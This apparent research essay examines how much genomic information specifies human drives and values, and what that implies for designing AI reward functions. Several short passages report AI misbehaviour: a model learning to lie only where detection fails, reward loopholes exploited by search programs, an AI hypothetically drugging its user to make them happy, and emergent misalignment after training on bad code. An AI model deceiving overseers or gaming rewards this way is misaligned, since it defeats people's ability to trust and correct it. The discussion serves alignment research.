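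The evidence on age is also less uniform than Miller's argument requires. Heritability rises most steeply with age for intelligence, which isn't a value. For personality, a meta-analysis that Miller cites found that heritability falls slightly as people get older.

The brain scans are also compatible with Byrnes's view, since he counts the cortex's large-scale layout as innate. An artificial network that recognizes images can likewise start with a carefully designed layout and random connection strengths.

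Miller's own description of personality fits Byrnes's explanation rather well. He says extraverts find company more rewarding, agreeable people value compassion more, and bold animals find it more rewarding to investigate predators. If he is right, much of the heritable variation he cites could be variation in the strength of drives that everyone has.

Miller was not persuaded that genes have trouble with abstract concepts. He called that claim an argument from a failure of imagination, since nobody fully understands how genes build a finger, yet they build one. Jumping spiders have extra eyes that detect predators behind them, and he considered such adaptations a fear of death in every sense that matters to evolution. He thought biologists should first ask what problem a behavior solves and study the neural wiring afterwards.

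Turner agreed that evolution makes animals avoid death but doubted that it can build a circuit that responds only to the thought of death. He imagined frogs that learn to recognize a deadly undercurrent with no distinctive look or feel. Evolution might be unable to make them fear it from birth, and biologists who studied the frogs' many other adaptations would never notice the failure. He is right that a list of successful adaptations can't show that evolution has no such limits, but his example is hypothetical and doesn't show that the limits exist, so the exchange didn't settle the question.

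They disagreed less about the amount of information in the genome than it seemed. Miller said that genes leave out whatever a child's surroundings reliably supply, an idea he credits to Cosmides and Tooby. He doesn't like to call this learning, because lungs also need air to grow properly and nobody would say that they learn their shape from it. But a genome that relies on the environment in this way can be shorter, whether or not the process is called learning.

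### Thousands of tiny effects

Since the early 2000s, researchers have also been able to look for the genetic variants responsible. In a genome-wide association study, they compare many people's DNA at up to millions of positions to find which variants go with a trait. Earlier reports of single genes with large effects on personality or mental health mostly turned out to be false. Thousands of variants influence these traits, each with a tiny effect.

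Years of education is one of the most studied traits because nearly every survey asks about it. In 2022, Aysu Okbay and colleagues found 3,952 variants linked to it in a sample of about 3 million people. A typical one went with a week or two of extra schooling. Researchers can add up such effects into a polygenic score, which predicts a trait from a person's DNA. Byrnes's essay gives Turkheimer's figures for how well these scores work:

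| Trait | Variation predicted among unrelated people | After allowing for the parents' DNA |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 34% | 28% |
| Years of education | 13% | 3% |
| Personality or depression | Under 5% | Not given |

The score for education loses most of its predictive power in the last column because parents' genes also affect the home they provide. Miller acknowledged in 2022 that there were no very good genome-wide studies of political, religious and moral attitudes yet, so his case relied mostly on twin studies.

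Scientists disagree about why the scores for personality predict so much less than twin studies suggest they should. Byrnes thinks the main reason is that genes affect personality in combination. In one large study of neuroticism, identical twins correlated at 0.42 to 0.49, but ordinary siblings at only 0.07 to 0.14. If the effects of the variants simply added up, siblings should correlate about half as strongly as identical twins. Siblings share far fewer combinations of variants than identical twins do, which would explain the gap.

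Gene variants can affect a trait in combination without interacting inside a cell. In Byrnes's example, people get serious sports injuries if they both love thrills and have weak bones. If 1,000 variants affect each of these traits, a million pairs of variants affect injuries, each far too weakly to detect. Divorce is also heritable, and he suggests that it can result from either infidelity or depression. A value could also depend on several innate traits, none of which resembles it.

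The number of variants is a poor guide to the length of the innate specification. Suppose 10,000 common variants influence temperament, each in two versions. Everyone has two copies of most genes, so recording which versions a person carries takes at most 20,000 bits, or 2.5 kilobytes. Those bits describe only the differences between people. The instructions that everyone shares could take up a thousand times as much space, and neither twin studies nor genome-wide studies would detect them.

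### How many ways can people differ?

Miller's evidence does count against the view that learning erases innate differences. Byrnes cites a 1990 study by Thomas Bouchard and colleagues in which identical twins raised in different homes had personalities almost exactly as similar as those of twins raised together. So whatever genes contribute must keep acting for decades, as a reward function would.

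The evidence also rules out a very crude innate part, such as five drives of the same strength in everybody. If people's genes made their values vary in 30 independent ways, at least 30 innate settings would have to be able to vary separately. Some of these settings might be learning rates, hormone levels or features of the body instead of drives.

Heritable differences in values needn't take up much space in the genome. Twenty drives that each came in five strengths would allow 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, different temperaments, and recording one person's settings would take 47 bits. Describing the drives themselves would take much more information, but that description could be the same for everyone.

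Byrnes hopes genetic studies will help identify the real settings. If a group of variants raises or lowers the risk of several outcomes in the same proportions, the variants probably act through something those outcomes share. This could reveal which innate traits differ between people, but not the drives that are identical in everyone.

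## If the innate specification is short, are human values simple?

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued for many years that human values have no short description. This can be true even if the genomic bottleneck limits people to a compact set of innate drives and learning biases, because his thesis is about what people come to care about rather than what they are born with.

### The complexity of value

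Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an article on a reference site that Yudkowsky helped to create, considers a programmer who must set an AI's goals permanently, with no chance for the AI to learn more about people later. According to the article's thesis, goals that made the AI act well would have to contain a great deal of information, and any goal that fit in a few lines would turn out badly.

The article starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake, including health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, love, fairness, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. Some of these can't be treated merely as means to others, even though a little more freedom, for example, usually makes people happier. A powerful AI that cared only about happiness would have more effective methods than giving people freedom, such as keeping a large number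 of brains in constant bliss.

Even happiness is hard to define. LessWrong's *Complexity of value* gives the example of a programmer who asks an AI for worthwhile happiness. The AI first suggests filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some correction, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure center, and then a person living in a simulation. Each time, the programmer has to add something that the earlier explanations didn't imply. Leaving out one part could also spoil the result. The article compares this to dialing nine of the ten digits in a friend's phone number correctly, which doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend.

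Arbital also argues from counting that we should expect attempts to compress human values to fail, since fewer than one in 10²⁴ strings of 1,000 bytes has a description even ten bytes shorter. This is weak evidence, because values may be like the digits of pi, which look random but have a short description. The failed definitions are better evidence, although they show only that nobody has found a short description yet.

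The two sides also mean different things by "short". Arbital claims that Frankena's list wouldn't fit on one page of Python code. At 50 lines to a page, the 5,000 lines Byrnes estimates for the hypothalamus would fill a hundred pages. That is tiny compared with the brain's wiring, but by Arbital's standard even the innate specification is complicated.

### The generator and the values

Arbital's thesis rules out only simple goals that a programmer writes in directly. It allows for a simple program that works out what people value by observing them. The innate specification is indirect in a similar way, since it generates a person's values from their experiences.

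Let V stand for a person's values, G for the innate specification, and E for everything that happens to her, including chance events while her brain develops. If V results from G and E, then:

- K(V) ≤ K(G) + K(E) + c

K is Kolmogorov complexity, which is description length when the description is a computer program. In words, the description length of a person's values is at most that of the innate specification, plus that of her life experience, plus a constant c. The constant covers the instructions for working out how a brain with a given specification would develop in given circumstances. Anyone with the specification, a description of her experience and these instructions could work out her values.

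The second term can be much larger than the first. *Gunnar Zarncke's Shortform* quotes an estimate that the human senses take in at least a gigabit per second, while a person's overall throughput is about 10 bits per second. Twenty years at 16 waking hours a day is about 420 million seconds.

- At 1 gigabit per second: 4.2 × 10¹⁷ bits, about 53 petabytes
- At 10 bits per second: 4.2 × 10⁹ bits, about 530 megabytes

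Zarncke thinks the slower rate measures how fast people can act, so it probably underestimates how much information they take in. Even at that rate, the total is about eight times the 64 megabytes of human DNA under selection.

Neither figure is a good estimate of K(E), because much of what people see and hear is repetitive and would compress well. Most of it probably doesn't affect their values either. The inequality also sets only an upper limit on the complexity of those values, since someone with a lifetime of varied experience could still care only about sugar. So although the inequality doesn't prove that human values are complex, it shows that a short innate specification needn't keep them simple.

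### Two sisters

Suppose a family of herders in Mongolia adopted the baker's identical twin at birth. The sisters have the same drives. Both like sweet things, hate being alone and want the people around them to think well of them. The baker grew up among people who admired good bread, while her sister's neighbors admire skill with difficult horses and generosity to guests. Her sister therefore takes pride in her horses and her hospitality, and has never thought about the texture of bread.

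Their genes can't account for the difference between them, so it must come from their lives. The sisters may well have similar temperaments, as studies of twins raised apart suggest, but someone who knew only that both are sociable and stubborn couldn't tell which of them cares about horses.

*Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) proposes that people learn most of their value concepts through language, while innate rewards help give those concepts good or bad associations. This would produce the result above, though the essay describes itself as speculative and probably wrong in many details. On this account, a whole society shares much of E, so a description of everyone's values in the sister's village would need to cover the shared language and customs only once.

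Knowing where a value came from doesn't make it any shorter to describe. The baker's love of bread grew partly out of her taste for sugar, but sugar alone wouldn't satisfy it.

According to Arbital, the search for truth has a simple core, which is to prefer simple hypotheses that fit the evidence, but values have no such core. People evolved to answer questions about fruit trees and snakes, and the same core later allowed them to discover general relativity. An AI that handled a few moral problems well might still fail on the next, because it would have no core of values to learn. A compact set of drives wouldn't provide one. If the sisters both became physicists, they should eventually agree about gravity, but they could go on admiring different things.

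### A short program that nobody could run

Kolmogorov complexity measures program length and ignores running time. A person's life is part of the physical world, and the known laws of physics are short. Given unlimited computing power, a program could simulate the universe from the beginning and then pick out a particular woman in a bakery.

Locating her would take little information. The observable universe has a volume of about 4 × 10⁸⁰ cubic meters and is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old.

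- To pick out one cubic meter: log₂(4 × 10⁸⁰) = 268 bits
- To pick out one second: log₂(4 × 10¹⁷) = 58 bits

If the universe also began in a simple state, its laws, its starting state and an address of about 40 bytes could replace the whole experience term, and her values would have a very short description.

There are two problems with this. If quantum events are truly random, the program also needs a record of the ones that affected her life, and that record could be long. The program would also be impossible to run. Zarncke guesses that a few thousand transistors could implement the basic laws of physics, but simulating reality with them would need an enormous amount of memory and be very slow.

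Arbital's version of the thesis excludes such cases. A machine with only 100 internal states might in principle find human values by rerunning evolution until it produced a species like ours. Along the way it might create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species, which would be both appalling and impractical. The thesis therefore covers only descriptions that people could realistically and acceptably use. With a limit on running time, E can no longer be derived from physics and has to come from a record of what happened.

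### Does learning someone's values require a bottleneck?

Zarncke thinks the bottleneck makes human values simpler in one respect. In *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, posted on January 23, 2026, he argues that AI can learn human values only because evolution squeezed motivation through a small number of channels, those through which Byrnes's steering subsystem influences the rest of the brain. If many separate rewards have to share a few channels, some information gets lost. Zarncke suggests that this loss explains why people's values are inconsistent and leaves an observer with less to work out.

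He bases his calculation on a formula from Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004). Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an expert's behavior. A driver, for example, trades off speed, distance from other cars and choice of lane. The program is given these features in advance, but not how much weight the driver gives to each. Using a number of separate demonstrations, it searches for a way of driving that would score nearly as well as the driver's under the driver's own weights.

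Suppose there are k features, and the program's total score may fall short of the driver's by at most ε. Abbeel and Ng proved that the program succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of demonstrations, m, satisfies:

- m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

As before, γ sets the weight given to later rewards. A γ of 0.9 corresponds to looking about 10 steps ahead, and a γ of 0.99 to about 100. Zarncke sets ε to 0.1 and δ to 0.05. With ten features and a γ of 0.9, the formula gives 200,000 × ln 400, or about 1.2 million demonstrations.

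| | k = 10 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 1.2 million | 212 million |
| γ = 0.99 | 120 million | 21 billion |

Having ten features instead of a thousand reduces the number of demonstrations needed by a factor of 177, which Zarncke rounds to 200. He writes that "we are doomed" if learning complex values takes at least 20 billion demonstrations. He says he is confident in the direction of the result but not in the numbers.

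The formula doesn't support that conclusion. Abbeel and Ng proved that this many demonstrations are enough, but a learner may need fewer. Also, ε has the same units as the total reward, which can reach 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ is 0.99. An ε of 0.1 therefore allows an error of 0.1% of the maximum, not the 10% that Zarncke describes. With a tolerance of 10% of the maximum, the same formula gives about 12,000 demonstrations for ten features and 2.1 million for a thousand.

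The factor of 177 doesn't hold up either. Three years after Abbeel and Ng, Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, proved a similar result without the k in front:

- m ≥ 2/(ε′(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ), where ε′ is at most a third of ε

Abbeel and Ng measured the learner's error across all the features together, so small errors on a thousand features added up. But the weights sum to at most 1, so the error in the total score can't exceed the largest error on any single feature. With γ at 0.99, the newer formula gives about 108 million demonstrations for ten features and 191 million for a thousand, less than twice as many. Syed and Schapire believe the improvement applies to Abbeel and Ng's method too. On this evidence, limiting motivation to a few channels makes values only slightly easier to learn.

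### Few dimensions or a short description

Zarncke also cites research on language models in which a few components captured most of the change produced by training on human preferences. One commenter on his post added that models trained to write bad code may also start giving false medical advice and supporting Hitler. One or a few directions in a model's internal activity often control this change, so the model's understanding of morality might be quite simple.

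Another commenter objected that something with few dimensions can still need a long description. A direction for goodness is a scale for things the model already represents. Models probably have a direction for elephants too, but a single 16-bit number wouldn't be enough to explain elephants to an alien.

The number of features doesn't determine how long their description must be. In one experiment, Abbeel and Ng had an agent move around a 128 by 128 grid, which they divided into 64 blocks with one feature for each. That makes 64 dimensions, but one line of code could define them all. By contrast, ten weights on a 16-step scale take only 40 bits, but if the features they apply to are things like fairness and friendship, defining those features might take megabytes.

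The first commenter accepted much of this but pointed out that the concept of goodness must still fit inside the model. A model with 8 billion parameters, at one byte each, takes up 8 gigabytes, and its concept of goodness shares that space with everything else stored there. That limit is 125 times the size of the human DNA under selection, so a definition of goodness could fit in the model and still be too large for the genome.

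A further objection is that the genome may have nothing to do with whatever simplicity human values have. A learning algorithm has to favor simple solutions to find good ones, so learned values would tend to be somewhat simple even if the genome were huge. A short reward function also doesn't guarantee simple values, because the brain learns from complicated data. The commenter who raised this doesn't consider human values simple, only small enough to leave room in the brain for other things. The objection seems right, and the inequality leads to the same conclusion about the reward function.

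Zarncke proposes a test in which people choose between pairs of options that involve their values, and researchers measure how quickly the answers become predictable. If values have about ten dimensions, he expects further questions to improve the predictions much less after roughly 150 comparisons. The result would describe the learned values of adults, but it couldn't show that the channels from the steering subsystem had limited those values.

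### Telling values from mistakes

Abbeel and Ng's program can match a driver's performance without identifying what the driver wants, and it will drive badly if the driver does. Working out people's values is harder, because people make mistakes in pursuing them.

A natural approach is to prefer the simplest explanation of what someone does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that this isn't enough. They divide an explanation of behavior into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into actions and includes all the person's biases. Many different pairs predict exactly the same behavior. Here are four explanations of why the baker gets up at five on most mornings and occasionally oversleeps:

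| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Good bread and happy neighbors | Sensibly, with some lapses |
| Nothing | By following a fixed list of what to do in each situation |
| To do whatever she in fact does | Perfectly |
| Bad bread and unhappy neighbors | By doing the reverse of what would get her what she wants, with the same lapses |

Any explanation that predicts everything she does must contain about as much information as a full description of her behavior. The second and third explanations contain almost nothing else, so they are about as short as possible. The first is probably longer, because it also has to distinguish what she wants from her lapses. The fourth is about as long as the first, because it only reverses the signs. A preference for short explanations therefore favors the second and third, which are absurd, and can't rule out the fourth, which is also absurd.

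These comparisons depend somewhat on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation was the shortest, but they would first have to know which explanation was sensible. More observation wouldn't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer can already predict every action. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they go wrong, which can't be learned from behavior alone.

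Such assumptions might not take much space. Syed and Schapire's program can do better than the expert it watches if someone tells it which features are good and which are bad. For ten features, that takes ten yes-or-no answers. Those answers would be enough to rule out the idea that the baker wants bad bread.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result concerns only behavior, so evidence about the brain could supply some of the missing information. If researchers found the circuit that makes salt rewarding to a rat short of sodium, they could dismiss the theory that the rat hates salt and is bad at avoiding it. Learned values are harder to judge. Suppose the baker eats a fourth pastry because it tastes good and regrets it an hour later. A complete map of her hypothalamus might explain the appetite, but it wouldn't settle whether her mistake was eating the pastry or regretting it.

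## Why might a short reward function still be hard to find?

A short reward function can be hard to find because each extra bit of length doubles the number of candidates. Testing a candidate can also be slow, since its effects may appear only after a lifetime of learning. If Byrnes is right that a few thousand lines would describe the hypothalamus, we know roughly how long the function is, but knowing its length hardly helps us write it.

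### Trying every possibility

There are 2ⁿ different strings of n bits. If a reward function were only 100 bits long, about the size of a dozen typed letters, a billion computers that each tested one string per second would need about 40 trillion years to try every string of that length. At 250 kilobytes, the length of Byrnes's pseudocode, the number of possible strings has about 600,000 digits.

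A real test would take much longer than a second. A programmer can quickly see whether a sorting program works, but a reward function has its effects through learning. To find out what children would come to value if they were born with a slightly stronger wish for approval, someone would have to follow many of them into adulthood, because upbringing and luck also affect what each child comes to value.

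If partly right answers work partly well, a search can keep each improvement and build on it, as natural selection does. A random password is hard to guess because a guess with one wrong bit fails just like any other.

### Keeping each improvement

*A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) gives the example of a trait, such as a new sense organ, that takes 40 bits of new design information and gives an animal 20% more offspring. If all 40 bits had to be right at once, only about one animal in a trillion would have the trait by chance.

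Suppose instead that the trait can evolve in ten stages of 4 bits, each of which adds 2% to the number of offspring. One animal in 16 has the first stage by chance. After about 130 generations, half the population has it and the second stage can begin. The whole trait takes about 1,300 generations, or 0.03 bits per generation. Worden leaves out the time new variants take to arise. The ten stages have 16 possibilities each, or 160 in total, compared with a trillion for all 40 bits together.

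Selection can build a reward function in stages only if the intermediate stages are useful. Artem Kaznatcheev has shown that when the effects of mutations depend on one another in certain ways, evolution may be unable to reach even a local peak, a design that no single mutation would improve. So there could be short, useful reward functions that selection never found.

Marblestone suspects that selection has still stored a lot of knowledge in the brain's many cost functions. He told Patel that evolution had many chances to record which ways of training a young brain worked, though he calls this a hunch.

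### How many bits per generation?

According to *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory*, the geneticist Motoo Kimura was one of the first to treat natural selection as a way of gaining information about the environment. In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), Kimura defined genetic information by how unlikely it would be to arise by chance. His standard rate was about 0.29 bits per generation. He estimated that the higher animals had gained about 10⁸ bits, or 12.5 megabytes, in the 500 million years since the Cambrian period began.

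Worden published a similar limit in 1995. He counts information in an animal's traits instead of its DNA, so a species that goes from an even mix of blue and brown eyes to all blue has gained one bit. If each pair of parents has N offspring on average, the long-term gain is at most about log₂(N/2) bits per generation:

- Four offspring: log₂ 2 = 1 bit
- Sixteen offspring: log₂ 8 = 3 bits

If half the young die before they can breed, natural selection can add roughly one bit of information, or one yes-or-no choice, to the design of the species each generation. As an illustration, Worden assigns a tenth of a bit per generation to the brain. Over 100 million generations, that gives an approximate ceiling of 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes, on the design of any animal's brain. Byrnes's pseudocode would take up a fifth of that.

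In 2007, Yudkowsky estimated how much information selection can protect from copying errors. Mammals miscopy about one DNA letter in 100 million per generation. He reasoned that removing each harmful mutation takes one death or one failure to reproduce, so selection could maintain only about 100 million letters, or 25 megabytes. That is less than half of the 64 megabytes that Rands and colleagues' estimate implies.

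In Yudkowsky's own computer simulation, halving the mutation rate roughly quadrupled the amount of information that selection could maintain, rather than doubling it as his argument implied. Sexual reproduction shuffles genes, so some offspring get far more harmful mutations than others. If the animals with the most mutations are the most likely to die, one death can remove many mutations at once. Yudkowsky withdrew the calculation but continued to think that some limit exists.

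The physicist David MacKay argued in 1999 that sex greatly speeds up evolution. In his model, a genome has G bits, each either good or bad, and an animal's fitness is the number of good ones. Without sex, a population gains up to about 1 bit per generation. With sex, the offspring vary by about √G bits, so removing the worse half raises the average by a similar amount. For a genome of 10⁸ bits, the gain is about 10,000 bits per generation. That rate can't last, because it would make the whole genome perfect after roughly 10,000 generations.

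Worden objects that fitness doesn't add up like this. An eye or a chain of chemical reactions may fail completely if one part is wrong, so he thinks multiplying the contributions of different genes is more realistic. This objection is good for parts that all have to work together, but weaker for traits like height or temperament, which depend on thousands of variants with tiny effects. Multiplying many factors close to 1 also gives nearly the same result as adding up small gains.

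The most general result so far is in Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*. They measure information by how far selection shifts the likely outcomes of evolution away from what would happen without it. They prove that:

- Bits gained per generation ≤ k × N × C

N is the size of the population, and C measures how much fitness varies within it. k is 2 if selection acts on both parents and 1 if reproduction is asexual. If N is 10,000, C is 0.03 and k is 2, the limit is 600 bits per generation.

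Selection can get close to this limit only when it acts weakly on each gene. Strong selection gains more information in total but less per unit of C, because much of its effect is on how fast a variant spreads rather than whether it eventually takes over the population. In the extreme case, where only carriers of a new variant can breed, the gain falls to one bit per unit of C, however large the population. Kimura and Worden got lower limits because their calculations left out chance.

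Hledík and colleagues also simulated a population of 40 individuals in which 1,000 genes each slightly affected one trait. Each gene contributed only 0.088 bits, because selection barely changed its odds, but together the genes held 88 bits. This makes high rates more plausible for traits influenced by many genes with small effects, which probably include the strength of many drives.

### What could our own ancestors have added?

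Converting these rates into a total for the human line requires knowing how many generations have passed since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Langergraber, Prüfer and colleagues (2012) found that chimpanzee parents are about 25 years old on average when their young are born, compared with about 29 for humans. They dated the split to between 7 and 13 million years ago (*Generation times in wild chimpanzees and gorillas suggest earlier divergence times*). A more recent analysis, *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, puts it at 5.5 to 6.3 million. Together these figures give a range of 190,000 to 520,000 generations, and a split a little over 7 million years ago gives 250,000 to 300,000.

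At one bit per generation, 250,000 to 300,000 generations yield 31 to 38 kilobytes. The table uses 275,000.

| Rate | Bits per generation | Total since the split |
|---|---|---|
| Worden's example of a 40-bit trait | 0.03 | 1 kilobyte |
| Kimura's standard rate | 0.29 | 10 kilobytes |
| Worden's limit with four offspring per pair | 1 | 34 kilobytes |
| Hledík and colleagues' limit, with the values above | 600 | 21 megabytes |

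The last two rows differ by a factor of 600, and the four rates don't all measure information in the same way. Hledík and colleagues note that a million generations at their rate could fill 10% of the human genome, but they doubt this happened. Some selection was probably strong and therefore inefficient, and changing conditions may have reversed earlier gains. The true figure could be far below 21 megabytes and still well above 34 kilobytes.

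If the rate was near one bit, our ancestors had little room for new drives. The 34 kilobytes would have to cover changes to the legs, teeth, gut and immune system as well as the brain. If a tenth went to the brain, it would get 3.4 kilobytes, a small fraction of the 250 kilobytes in Byrnes's pseudocode. Most drives would then have to be much older than our species. Mice also have circuits for hunger, thirst and company, which supports this whatever the rate was.

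Worden uses similar reasoning to argue that language must rely mainly on abilities that other primates already had. The same could be true of the desire for social standing, which Sutskever believes evolved fairly recently. Setting each of 20 old drives to one of five strengths takes only 47 bits, so even at the slowest rate in the table, our ancestors had time to change the strength of every drive they inherited.

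Even if the reward function is short, evolution needed a great many trials to find it. A breeding population of 10,000 over 275,000 generations comes to 2.75 billion lives. At one bit per generation, that is about 10,000 lives per bit. Each trial was a whole life among other people, so anyone repeating the search on a computer would have to simulate families, friends and rivals as well as the learners themselves.

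### Searching for rewards on a computer

Computer scientists have run much smaller searches since at least 1991, when David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated creatures evolving in a world with food and predators. Each creature inherited two small neural networks. One chose its actions, and the other evaluated whether its situation was good or bad. The first network could learn from these evaluations. Populations that could both evolve and learn survived longer than those that could do only one.

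Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, studied how the best reward for a learner relates to its designer's goal. Their agent moved around a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness was the number of time steps it spent not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but the agent couldn't eat while it was thirsty.

The researchers tested 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave a value to every combination of hunger and thirst. These were the best values:

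| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent therefore received slightly less reward if it was also thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best one based on hunger alone included such a penalty. The best penalty was 0.04, and agents rewarded too much for not being thirsty spent their time avoiding thirst and ate too little.

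This agent learned by trial and error, and drinking helped it eat only after several more moves, so an immediate reward for drinking made the link easier to learn. An agent that could work out the best plan from the start would not need that reward. The best reward function therefore depends on the learner's limitations as well as on the goal. This helps explain why animals have drives for water and warmth instead of a single drive to leave descendants. It also means a designer who knows exactly what an agent should achieve may still not know what to reward.

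Singh and colleagues searched 3,240 possible reward functions, so specifying one takes less than 12 bits. Each simulated life lasted 75,000 steps, so trying every reward function once takes 243 million steps. They repeated the test in many versions of the world and with different learning settings. Adding 20 bits to the description would make this search about a million times longer. In 2010, Scott Niekum reported promising early results from evolving small reward programs for the same world instead of testing every option.

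Language models have made such searches much more efficient. In 2023, researchers at Nvidia and several universities introduced Eureka, in which GPT-4 reads a task description and part of the simulator's code, then writes 16 reward functions in Python. The system trains a simulated robot with each one and reports the results to GPT-4, which tries to improve on the best in the next round. Five rounds produce 80 candidates. Eureka's reward functions did better than ones written by human experts on 83% of the 29 tasks tested.

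A reward function of 1,000 characters takes up 8,000 bits, so 80 random guesses would have been useless. GPT-4 could begin with reasonable guesses because much of the search had in effect already taken place when it was trained on a great deal of human writing and code.

Eureka also needed a score, such as how far a robot had run or how often it had completed its task. Nobody has a comparable score for good values. As a partial substitute, the Eureka team let a person comment on how a simulated humanoid ran. Most of the 20 people who then compared the gaits preferred the new one, although it was slower. REvolve, a system presented in 2025, goes further by using people's comparisons of videos to decide which reward functions to keep.

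People can judge a gait from a short video, but judging whether an agent is honest or kind is much harder. They would need to know how it behaves when nobody is watching and in situations the test didn't include. Evolution did have a score, the number of surviving descendants, but a search for good values couldn't simply reuse it, because the process that produced compassion also produced spite.

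### A field of reward function design

In December 2025, Byrnes proposed creating a research field for designing reward functions. He observed that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning typically spends a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximize it. He sees a similar imbalance among neuroscientists interested in AI, who mostly study how the brain learns from rewards and give little attention to the hypothalamus and brainstem circuits that produce them.

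Small changes to a reward function can have very large effects. In Byrnes's example, a program that gets +1 for winning at Othello and −1 for losing becomes very good at winning, but swapping the two numbers makes it very good at losing.

A well-intentioned rule can also go wrong in less obvious ways. Penalizing an AI for lying is in practice the same as penalizing it only for getting caught, because the penalty can apply only to lies that somebody or something detects.

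Byrnes thinks a fairly simple reward function would be enough to make an AI extremely capable. He thinks finding one that also makes the AI care about people is much harder, and he acknowledges that there may not be one. He wants researchers to look for one both by studying the brain and by inventing new kinds of reward.

One reply is that AI developers can avoid most of the search by training models on human data. A reader of Byrnes's proposal pointed out that some companies already have one language model judge another's answers against written principles, and use the judgments as a reward. The reader thinks that training on human text makes many kinds of behavior possible and rewards then select among them. Selecting one of a million possible characters takes only about 20 bits, far fewer than specifying a character from scratch. But the judging model can still miss a lie, so the reward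 can still favor lying without getting caught.

Byrnes is mainly concerned with AI that would learn its concepts from scratch, as he thinks the cortex does. When another reader asked about inverse reinforcement learning, he replied that such an AI would first have to work out which of its own unlabeled concepts stood for a person or for that person's values. He also doubts that a very powerful AI would be safe if it learned what someone wanted at the moment and then wanted the same thing.

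Reading the reward function from the brain would also avoid the search, because evolution has already done it. The work would grow roughly in proportion to the number of rules instead of doubling with each added bit. If each of 5,000 rules took one experiment to identify, the project would be huge but feasible.

Identifying a single rule can take many experiments, as the work on hunger shows, and some rules may make sense only together. To test his account of human social instincts, Byrnes particularly wants detailed maps of how the relevant cells connect. The most precise methods are largely limited to animals, so the drives that matter most for human kindness may be among the last that researchers can understand.

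## Would a compact reward function give an AI human-like values?

If researchers identified the human reward function, AI developers could try to copy it, but people disagree about whether they would need to. Evolution used fairly crude rewards to produce people who care about one another, and some AI safety researchers conclude that developers don't have to specify good values exactly either. Others think that very few reward functions would lead to anything like human values.

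### The only working example

In 2022, Turner and Pope urged AI safety researchers to study how people come to care about things. Researchers had proposed mathematical schemes for making an AI value something simple, such as diamonds, but had little evidence that any would work. Some people care about diamonds, and many more care about dogs, so brains must have some process that produces such values.

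Critics replied that people may cooperate mainly because they have similar power, and that people treat weaker animals much worse. Supporters answered that vegans care about creatures much less powerful than themselves. They also pointed out that the principles of bird flight still apply to cargo planes, even though no bird can lift a ton.

That is a good reason to study people, but some later writers go further and argue that if one simple function of an animal's sensations could produce human values, with help from culture, many other simple functions probably could too. Developers also have more control than evolution did, because they can choose an AI's training data and reward particular actions.

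Our reward function is weak evidence about what other reward functions would produce, because natural selection didn't pick it at random. Our ancestors lived in groups, where caring about relatives and allies often helped them survive. Selection could have favored drives that led to such care even if only one reward function in a trillion did so. Observing eight billion people doesn't amount to eight billion independent tests, because they all have nearly the same design.

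Animals raised by people provide a little more evidence. In *Two paths forward*, Byrnes notes that people have raised wolves and chimpanzees from birth with plenty of affection and firm rules, and that this often ends in terrible injuries. A chimpanzee's drives are probably closer to ours than anything a programmer would write from scratch. Chimpanzees also learn differently from people, so the comparison is imperfect, but it counts against the idea that a loving home can make up for almost any reward function.

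### Watching people in a queue

Byrnes agrees that the human reward function is compact, but he thinks even compassion depends on it. In *New version of Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety*, he expects future AI to have a slot for a reward function too, where programmers could put any code they liked. He thinks the wrong code would make the AI callously indifferent to people.

The chess program AlphaZero shows why a short reward function isn't enough by itself to give an AI human-like values. It gets +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. After training, its judgments of chess positions contain far more information than that rule, but they are all about winning at chess.

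One of Byrnes's critics expects learning systems to turn out much the same despite modest changes to their rewards. Twin studies give this some support, since people seem to inherit drives of different strengths and most still care about their friends and families. But those people all have roughly the same set of drives, and an AI designed by a programmer might have a different set.

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes describes how the world might look to someone with no social drives. This person sees a man called Ahmed in a queue and learns that people who wait there get ice cream. If she wants ice cream, she joins the queue. She may also work out what Ahmed wants and how he feels, but to her this is only information, much as a hunter can understand a deer without wishing it well. Most people would also feel sorry for Ahmed if he looked sad, or be somewhat inclined to do what everyone else was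 doing. Byrnes attributes these reactions to innate drives, so an AI that learned only from rewards wouldn't have them unless somebody designed them in.

Byrnes goes further in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026). He argues that an AI that could run a company for years would need some way of finding actions that work. If it searched for whatever best achieved its goals, even a harmless-sounding goal could become dangerous. For example, an AI that wanted its user to be happy might forcibly drug them. Byrnes bases this partly on researchers' experience with programs that search this way, which often exploited loopholes in their rewards. That experience makes loopholes a serious concern, though the programs were far simpler than the AI he has in mind.

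### Drives that check one another

*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, by Chen and Macosko, suggests that AI systems may have too few drives. Developers usually train a language model on text, then adjust its behavior using a reward model built from people's judgments of its answers. Animals, by contrast, have many opposing drives from the start. Chen and Macosko suggest that it may be difficult to give AI good goals because developers are trying to guide a powerful learner without a similarly elaborate set of drives.

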